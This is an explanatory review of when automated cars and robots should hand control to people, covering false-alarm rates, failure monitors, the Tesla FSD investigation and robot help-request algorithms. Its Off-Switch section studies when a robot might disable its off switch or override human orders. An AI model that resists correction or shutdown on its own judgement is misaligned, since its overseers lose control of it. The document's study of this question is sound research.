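Suppose the software fails in one of every 10,000 short intervals of driving. The detector catches 99% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. In a million intervals:

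| | Intervals | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. If each interval lasts ten seconds, the driver gets a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes and a real one about every 28 hours.

A single alarm therefore raises the probability of failure from 0.01% to about 1%. Under the worked example's assumptions, the expected loss is about 0.98 if the car carries on after an alarm and 1.5 if it hands over to the attentive driver, so the car should keep driving even though the detector appears very accurate.

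Catching more failures hardly helps, since a detector that caught all of them would raise only one more true alarm in the million intervals. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. A designer could try waiting for two alarms in a row, because 1% of 1% is 0.01%. But the second alarm comes ten seconds later, which may be too late. The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent, but an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm may still be in view and trigger the next.

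The usual worry is that people who hear many false alarms stop responding to them (often called the "cry wolf" effect). A related effect is that people tend to miss rare signals, including in visual search. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for targets that make up 10% or less of what people see, including in airport security and breast cancer screening. A driver who checks the road after every alarm and finds a real problem once in 100 checks is well within that range.

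In their own experiment, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, as if a model had deferred the images to them. People classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. So accuracy fell on the common kind of image, whereas the visual-search results would predict more errors on the rare kind. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, although this explanation comes from exploratory analysis. Participants also never learned whether they were right. A driver usually finds out within seconds that an alarm was false, so the visual-search results are probably the better guide to driving. In either case, the deferral rule can change people's accuracy by changing the mix of cases they see.

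*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on needless requests, from an experiment with a real robot. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked images of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent alerts based on fixed thresholds, such as moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, it used a policy trained to send alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help, which is much the same comparison as in the deferral rule.

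| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, people received fewer alerts, got more done and reported less effort. Workload scores were also lower with the cruder threshold alerts than with no alerts, and participants said that alerts spared them from watching the robot constantly. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of false alarms, because the learned policy changed both the number and the timing of alerts. About half of the threshold alerts also led to something useful, far more than one in 100. Jiang and colleagues therefore show that selective requests help, but not how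 people would behave if nearly every request were needless.

### Should the machine accept correction?

A person may also step in without being asked, and the designer has to decide whether the machine should let them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is meant to benefit the human, but has only an uncertain estimate of how much an action is worth to them. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

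Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who knows the true value and chooses correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, so a robot designed to choose what is worth most to the human has no reason to disable its off switch. Waiting is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

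People make mistakes, which weakens the result. If the human in this example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting at once unless the human is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only when the human is wrong less than about 4% of the time. The more certain the robot is, the less human error it takes to make ignoring the human look worthwhile. The general formula in *The Off-Switch Game* likewise weighs the robot's uncertainty, and how closely the human's choices follow the true value, against the loss from overriding a guess that was probably right. In the extreme case of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

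This supports letting a competent adult override a car, but the game leaves out some of what makes driving hard. The game has no penalty for waiting, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while it waits. Switching off has a value of zero in the game, even though a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. A robot can also be certain and wrong, and according to the paper, such an overconfident robot will be hard to correct.

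In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine what is lost when a robot always obeys. In their model, a human gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot can follow each order literally, or use the orders as evidence of what the human wants and act on that. If its model of the human is right, the robot can always do better than a blindly obedient one by sometimes disobeying, unless the human never errs. In the paper's example, a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

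Milli and colleagues nevertheless lean towards obedience, because the robot's model may be wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still did better than one that always obeyed. They propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, which was ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its model would have led it to the same action as a human's first order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

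A learned controller is quite likely to have such gaps, which is a good reason to let a driver's steering or braking override it. Air France 447 is a hard case for this view, because the flight computers accepted the nose-up commands that stalled the aircraft. But without reliable airspeed readings, they no longer had the information they needed to overrule the pilot safely.

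## How a perception system notices, or misses, its own failure

A deferral rule needs an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. In a car, that estimate has to come from the perception model or a separate monitor, and its quality depends heavily on the type of failure.

### Three kinds of failure

A sensor can degrade, for example when low sun shines into a camera, fog or dust hides the road, or dirt covers the lens. The image changes, often in ways that software can measure, such as a loss of contrast, so this kind of failure can trigger a takeover request.

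The sensors may also work perfectly while the scene is unlike the training data. A lorry lying on its side, with its underside facing the camera, is in plain view but looks little like the lorries the model learned from. A monitor that compares new input with the training data can sometimes flag such a scene and trigger a request for human help.

The hardest mistake to catch is a confident one on an ordinary scene, such as taking a red light for a green one. The image is sharp, the training data contained thousands like it, and the model gives its wrong answer a high confidence score. Nothing triggers a request for the driver to take over, so only a person watching the road can notice the mistake.

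There are probable examples on American roads. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that follows a route by itself while the driver supervises. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, a post on the Chinese blog 天天值得买 (2026) that republished a report by the news agency Xinhua. In six of them, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that FSD misread signals, though a car could also recognise a red light and still drive on because of a planning error.

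The three kinds can overlap. A letter from Senator Markey's office about FSD at railway crossings describes a system that misinterprets basic traffic infrastructure, especially in poor visibility or on complex roads.

### Confidence scores

A typical object detector takes a camera image and outputs boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The software keeps only the boxes that score above a threshold. A car could also issue a takeover request when the scores drop, provided the scores are accurate.

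A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts the detections into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct detections in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average score|

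Suppose half of the detections have an average score of 0.9, and 80% of them are correct. The other half have an average score of 0.5, and 50% are correct. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. Their accuracy measure reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right. The table gives the results for three of the detectors.

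| Detector | Fall in accuracy at night | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 54% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 63% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

The confidence scores of Faster R-CNN and DETR were unreliable even in good weather. YOLO11m's calibration was slightly better at night, even though its accuracy fell by more than half. It found 55% of pedestrians in the clear daytime images and only 36% at night. Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector produces, so the pedestrians it misses do not count. The night images came from a different dataset, which may explain part of the fall. Fog barely affected any of the five detectors in this test.

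One remedy is to lower the confidence threshold in bad conditions so that the software keeps more low-confidence detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms this produces. They allowed a detector to miss 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28–36% at night. Lowering the threshold to restore the 20% rate produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, and a car that reacted to even a few of those would brake constantly. On a separate set of fog, rain, snow and sand images, the same adjustment produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But a separate threshold for each kind of weather works only if the car can identify the weather, and the camera-based estimators that the researchers tested could not reliably identify fog.

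Taylor and colleagues propose that the designer should instead choose how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid one missed object, a number they call λ. If a box has probability p of being a real object, discarding it costs λ × p on average and keeping it costs 1 − p. The software should therefore keep the box when

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ at 19, the rule keeps any detection that is at least 5% likely to be real. This makes the trade-off explicit, much as Chow's penalty for rejecting an input did. But the rule applies only to objects for which the detector has produced a box, and a miss, Taylor and colleagues write, "leaves no trace at run time".

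### Disagreement among several models

A second model may catch what the first one missed. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, run them all on each input and compare the results. The networks should agree on inputs where the training data determined the answer, and may differ more on other inputs.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the models' probabilities as a stand-in for uncertainty, with stop signs as the test case. If four models give a stop sign probabilities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.87, the standard deviation is about 0.02. If they give 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.80, it is about 0.28, which a monitor could treat as a warning. But if all four give a real stop sign a probability of 0.05, the standard deviation is zero and the monitor gives no warning. Networks trained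 on the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Merging the models' boxes can also hide disagreement. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes groups of four lidar networks with a voting rule. The software reports a car only if at least three of the networks produce a box for it, and then averages their boxes. If only two networks find a car, the software drops it before applying any uncertainty threshold, even though an even split is a strong sign of trouble. Designers who want to use that sign have to record the split before the vote.

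Results in crowded scenes have been poor. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested separately trained networks and a method that takes less computation, running one network several times with random parts switched off. The software had trouble matching boxes from different runs that belonged to the same object. Both methods were less accurate than single-run methods and mostly overconfident. The extra runs added computing time without improving the results, which matters in a car that has to process many images every second. In *GroupEnsemble* (2026), however, a hybrid method beat separately trained networks on some measures with much less computation.

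A single model's outputs can also conflict as the car moves. *UfM* (2026) compares a network's distance estimates for the same point from different views. If they conflict, at least one is probably wrong, unless the object has moved. Correct estimates can then conflict too, which is a serious drawback on a road full of moving vehicles. An object's label can also change from one image to the next, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

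### Detectors of unfamiliar input

The methods so far look for doubt in a model's answers. An out-of-distribution detector instead checks whether the input resembles the training data. One common version works in four steps:

1. The perception network converts each training image into a list of internal numbers, called features.
2. Engineers fit a statistical model to show which combinations of features are common.
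3. On the road, the monitor gives each new image a novelty score, which is higher the rarer its features are.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether such scores predict errors, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

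For a network that maps nearby lanes, the best novelty score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.73, where a failure meant that the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The scores were close to chance for VAD, a network that plans the car's path. Novelty in the front camera's features gave an AUROC of 0.50, and novelty in a bird's-eye view of the scene gave 0.53.

An unusual building beside the road may produce a high novelty score without affecting the driving. A network can also plan badly at a junction that resembles thousands in its training data, so novelty detection can't be expected to catch confident mistakes on ordinary scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, treats these detectors as only one part of monitoring, which should also cover the sensor data, the context, and the model's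 speed and outputs.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Lidar does not depend on daylight, so it can work in the dark or in glare that washes out a camera image. If the lidar data show something solid 60 metres ahead and the camera detector detects nothing there, one of them is wrong. Comparing the two can expose a miss that does not show in the camera detector's own output.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a camera detector and a lidar detector object by object to find object attributes that explain when the detectors disagree. It argues that average accuracy reveals little about where a detector fails. Software that combines the two sensors could use the results to decide which to rely on for a given object.

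Disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it will brake for obstacles that aren't there, but if it waits for both to agree, it will miss any obstacle that either one misses. Thick fog can degrade both sensors at once. Lidar can't confirm the colour of a traffic light, so it doesn't protect against the red-light error. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but sun or dust may affect several cameras at once.

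### When one network maps images to steering

Most of the checks above use the perception model's list of detected objects. An end-to-end network, which maps images directly to steering or to a planned path, doesn't have to produce such a list, so there may be no detections to score or compare with the lidar data. A system can still compare the steering outputs of several end-to-end networks, but disagreement is harder to interpret because it may be safe to pass an obstacle on either side.

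The alternative is to train a monitor on past failures. Advani and colleagues' tests used VAD, a path planner that was trained end to end but keeps internal features for the map and nearby road users. It plans six points for the next three seconds. The researchers counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the path a human driver had taken, or if it included a collision that the human had avoided. By that definition, VAD failed in 31% of the test images.

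A monitor with access to VAD's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.84. A second monitor, which used only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path, reached 0.90, and adding the internal features did not measurably improve it. If this holds for other networks, someone outside the company could build a useful monitor without access to the model's internals. Discarding the 20% of plans that the second monitor rated riskiest cut the failure rate from 31% to 17%.

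These scores probably overstate how well such a monitor would protect anyone. A plan that follows the human's path a little more slowly can count as a failure, and it is easier to predict than a dangerous one. The monitors reached an AUROC of only about 0.70 when predicting plans that came within a metre of another road user. The planned path might look normal in such a case because the network never detected the other road user. The monitors scored well on errors in the car's heading largely because they recognised turns, where these errors are more common, but on sharp curves they did little better than chance.

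In these tests, VAD also planned from recordings of human driving rather than driving the car itself, so the results can't show whether it would have corrected an error a moment later or made it worse. False alarms would be a larger problem on the road, where failures are much rarer than in this dataset. Networks that map images directly to a robot's movements pose similar difficulties.

### The Tesla investigation

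Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining whether Tesla's FSD recognises poor visibility and warns drivers in time. FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" as part of the change, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation.

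A Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash on 28 November 2023. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, based on four reported crashes.

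By 18 March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26002, the number of crashes had risen to nine, with one person killed and one injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust or issued no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same camera problem had therefore disabled the driving and gone undetected by the system meant to warn of it.

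By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It apparently would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA says in its opening summary of EA26002 that its concerns cover both the original and the updated system. The new investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency is also looking at six more recent incidents.

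On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla went further and said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Outsiders have little to check the claim against, because Tesla has kept some of its evidence confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's responses has no public version.

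Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, but the true number may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA's summaries also do not compare the number with how often human drivers crash in glare or fog. The agency is investigating whether FSD gives a warning when its cameras are failing, not whether FSD is worse than a human driver.

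Level 2 drivers must watch the road and can see the fog or the sun, but they cannot easily tell how badly glare affects a camera when they can still see well enough themselves. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that will probably be slower to intervene, as the drivers in Victor's test-track experiments were when they expected the car to brake.

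In the letter, NHTSA requests material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Other questions cover how many true and false alarms two versions of the detection system produced, and whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking also made FSD miss more real hazards. The answers would show how Tesla has set the trade-off that Taylor and colleagues describe.

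Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and false alarms. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. As of early December 2026, there has been no recall or formal finding of a defect.

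### How much warning is possible

In the July letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) enters fog just as a stopped vehicle comes into view 100 metres ahead, at the limit of visibility. At that speed, the car will reach it in 3.3 seconds. Assume for illustration that the system takes one second to recognise the fog and another half-second to issue an alert, and that the driver brakes one second later.

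| Event | Time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle comes into view | 0 s | 100 m |
| System recognises the fog | 1.0 s | 70 m |
| Driver receives an alert | 1.5 s | 55 m |
| Driver starts to brake | 2.5 s | 25 m |

Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres to stop. It has only 25 metres left, so it hits the vehicle at about 84 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would have to start braking within 1.2 seconds of the vehicle coming into view, and that time has to cover all delays in the software and the driver's response. If the system also disengages half a second after the alert, the car travels 15 metres with nobody in control before the driver brakes.

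Recognising the fog before the car enters it would help far more than making the alert slightly faster. If the system can detect a fog bank from 300 metres away, the car is still ten seconds from its edge. With the same delay of a second and a half, the driver gets 8.5 seconds' warning before visibility drops. Glare at the top of a hill may not be detectable in advance.

The car could also slow down by itself, and one question in the letter is whether FSD brakes or decelerates before it disengages. At 15 metres per second, the car would travel 37.5 metres during the same delays and need another 16 to stop, about 46 metres short of the stopped vehicle.

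## How robots decide when to ask an operator for help

A robot arm at a workbench, unlike a car in fog, can usually stop and wait for a person. Researchers have therefore been able to try many rules for when to call an operator, mostly while the robot is still learning its task. The operator's help can then save the current attempt and give the controller an example to learn from.

### Watching the robot or waiting for a call

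Many learned controllers start with a network that learns to copy a person's demonstrations of the task. If the robot then makes a small mistake, it can end up in a position that no demonstration covered, where it will probably make a bigger one. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the half-trained controller act while an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, consider this a safety risk because the expert is not fully in control. They also expect people to choose worse actions when the machine seems slow to respond to their input.

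Under HG-DAgger, an operator watches the robot, takes full control when they think it necessary, and gives it back when satisfied. HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the same arrangement for controllers that learn by trial and error. Both methods need the operator's full attention. Lin, Deng and colleagues trained a robot arm on five tasks with HIL-SERL in *UniIntervene++* (2026), and the operator was in control for 54% of the training steps.

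Alternatively, software can detect when the robot needs help. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network to predict whether the controller's next action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over. This can cause many handovers. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) cut them by 60%, both in simulation and on a real robot handling fabric, with changes that included a stricter condition for returning control to the robot than for handing it to the expert.

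Predicted disagreement with the expert is only a rough guide to danger, because a gripper can safely take many paths through empty space but has to be accurate when it closes on an object.

### ThriftyDAgger and its budget

The same group's next algorithm, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), replaces predicted disagreement with two other scores. At each time step it works as follows:

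1. Five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the operator's actions, propose an action. The variance between their proposals is the novelty score.
2. Another network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current position. The risk score is 1 minus this estimate.
3. If either score is above its threshold, the operator takes over.
4. The operator keeps control until the controller's proposed action is close to what the operator is doing and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

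The risk score is for situations that are familiar but difficult. In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every demonstration included the threading, so it was not novel, but the ring could easily jam against the side of the peg.

The operator states a budget, such as requests in 1% of time steps, and the algorithm sets the handover thresholds from it, so nobody has to tune them by hand. With a 1% budget, each handover threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores the robot has produced so far. The robot therefore asks for help when its risk is in the top 1% of its past risk scores, and it gets control back only when its risk is below their median.

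The budget applies to each score separately, so total handovers can be nearly double the budget. In the ring test, novelty triggered handovers in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%. The budget limits how often the operator has to help, but not for how long. In an average successful training run, SafeDAgger called the operator 3.9 times for a total of 19.8 actions, while ThriftyDAgger called 0.9 times for a total of 43.6. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the operator as the actions they perform plus the time they lose in switching. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less only if each switch takes more than about eight time steps. This is plausible for an operator with other work to do, but less so for one already sitting at the controls.

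The controller learned more from the longer interventions. After training, it completed the task without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Without either the novelty score or the risk score, the figure fell to 49.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three methods that call the operator, they played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help, but with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots.

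| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

People who played cards until ThriftyDAgger called them got more work done with the robots than when they only watched. With LazyDAgger they did no better than when watching, and with SafeDAgger's frequent calls they did worse. Watching three robots at once is hard, so ThriftyDAgger's advantage may not hold for one person with one robot. SafeDAgger used a threshold recommended in its original paper, which classed about 20% of states as unsafe, and it might have done better with a better-chosen one. The simulator for the ring task pauses until the operator presses a key, so a slow response did no damage.

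### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Some requests for help are about what the person wants rather than how the robot should move. For example, somebody may tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo for such cases. A language model reads a description of the scene, writes four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "not listed here", and gives each a score. The scores add up to 1, but they may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo does not treat them as reliable probabilities.

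It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. The designer collects N example scenarios, notes what score the model gave to the right option in each, and ranks these scores from highest to lowest. If the designer will accept a failure rate of ε, the cut-off is the score in place k, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

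Suppose there are nine examples, and the right options scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For a failure rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.30. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead. The robot also asks for help when no option reaches the cut-off.

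This works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its right option is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it scores at least 0.30 and stays in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A worse model gives a lower cut-off or more evenly spread scores, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used an older language model that was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

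The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another with different objects and habits.
- The person picks the right option whenever it is in the set.
- The description of the scene is correct. If the perception model has missed the metal bowl, the language model can't ask about it.
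- The robot can carry out the step it has chosen.

Ren and colleagues tested a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of choosing a correct plan in 85% of trials. With help, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because the gripper could still drop things when the plan was correct. Without help, it completed the task in 51%.

The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so the failures could all involve one kind of object. If the model gives the metal bowl a score of 0.90, it is the only option left, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Small chances of failure add up in tasks with several steps, so KnowNo adjusts for this by ranking each example by the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks but asked for help at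 least once in 92% of them. A robot can meet almost any target by asking all the time, so the rate of requests matters as much as the guarantee.

### Why one threshold makes control flicker

A robot using KnowNo gets one answer from the operator and continues its task. When the operator physically takes over instead, the software must also decide when to return control to the robot. Using the same threshold for both handovers works badly.

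Suppose a robot hands control to an operator when its estimated risk rises above a threshold of 0.50 and resumes when the estimate falls below it. The robot gets stuck at a risk of 0.52, so the operator takes over and nudges the arm. The estimate drops to 0.49 and the robot immediately resumes control. Its controller has not been updated, so the arm heads back towards the position where it got stuck, the estimate climbs to 0.52 and the operator has to take over again. Even if the arm stayed still, a little camera noise could move the estimate back and forth across the threshold.

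If a robot asks for help and resumes control at the same risk level, it can switch back and forth repeatedly when the risk hovers near that level. LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger avoid this by setting a lower threshold for resuming than for asking. If the robot resumes only when the risk is below 0.20, for example, the operator has to bring it to a clearly safe position first. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat uses the same method when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

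In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a more elaborate version for a two-armed robot. The controller proposes a short sequence of movements, and a monitor scores the proposal by comparing it and the camera images with a memory of the training runs. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by scoring six successful demonstrations that they had kept out of training. The monitor rejects a proposal if its score is worse than roughly 95% of the scores from those demonstrations, and it calls in the operator after two rejections in a row. The robot can take back control only after two scores in a row within the better 70%.

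While the robot is in control, the monitor searches only its memory of the next part of the task, because similar images can call for different movements at different stages. While the operator is in control, the monitor searches its whole memory, since the operator may have finished part of the task. A robot that keeps repeating a failed grasp eventually runs out of matching stages, which triggers a handover. When Tang and Zhi switched off this stage tracking, the monitor caught 30% of such failures instead of all of them.

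The test of AutoIntervene covered a single step, opening the lid of a box. In ten runs somebody moved the box by 5 cm so that the grasp failed, and in ten others nothing went wrong. AutoIntervene made every necessary switch to the operator and back, and no unnecessary ones. A monitor with a single novelty threshold caught 80% of the failures, but only about one in six of its handovers was valid, and it interrupted nine of the ten trouble-free runs. Making that monitor wait longer before each handback delayed the next false alarm but did not prevent it.

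LazyDAgger failed in the opposite way. It has two thresholds, but it caught only 40% of the failures and never gave control back, because the operator's movements kept differing from the ones the controller proposed. So a gap between the thresholds helps little unless the score improves once the trouble is over. Twenty runs on one lid, arranged by the designers of the winning method, are weak evidence for ranking the methods, but they demonstrate both faults.

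Tang and Zhi's larger experiment covered seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. After two rounds of collecting corrections and retraining, the robots succeeded without help in 80.0% of attempts on average, up from 30.9%. When operators decided for themselves when to switch, the robots reached 68.6%, and the operators spent 180 seconds per task in control rather than 123. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control for too long, which fills the training data with movements the robot has already mastered. These figures measure how well the robots learned, not how safe they were while an operator stood by.

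### Predicting whether help is worth having

Under all of these rules, the robot checks whether it is in trouble but not whether the operator could do better. The learned alert policy in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* estimates both, and it beat fixed thresholds in the outdoor experiment described earlier.

Jiang and colleagues used 134 simulated missions in tunnels to train a network to decide when to alert an operator. The network learned to predict how much new ground the robot would cover by itself and after an intervention. The researchers rewarded alerts that led to progress and penalized alerts when the robot turned out not to need help. They also rewarded an alert if nobody responded and the robot stayed stuck, because the alert had been justified.

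To check whether the help was making the difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 moments from the simulated missions, each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average when it got help. However, the simulated operators always responded immediately, so the policy could not learn how delays affect the robot's performance.

Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++ replaces the operator in most of the routine work with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and the other plans a sequence of movements from the estimated positions of the objects. A scheduling network learns which helper to use and when to leave the controller alone. Using a helper incurs a penalty, and the scheduler regularly runs the controller without one because it might otherwise never detect that the controller had improved. A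 person can still override everything for safety.

| | HIL-SERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on five tasks | 83.7% | 89.7% |
| Training steps under human control | 54.0% | 0.8% |

A human or an automatic helper was still in charge for 56% of the training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. On one task, though, the controller's share rose from 36% to 91% as it improved. Much of the human effort had probably moved to an earlier stage, because the second helper has to suit the task. Without that helper, the final success rate was zero on the two tasks tested.

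Lin and colleagues describe a failure that shows why the second helper is useful. An arm guided only by a demonstrated path closed its gripper without grasping the ring, returned to the path, and finished the transfer movement without the ring. The second helper opened the gripper and tried the grasp again.

### How good the help is

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, and HG-DAgger trains the controller to copy whatever the person does. Both methods therefore rely on the person being right, which is a safer assumption when the person is choosing which bowl a robot should pick up than when they are steering it out of a difficult position.

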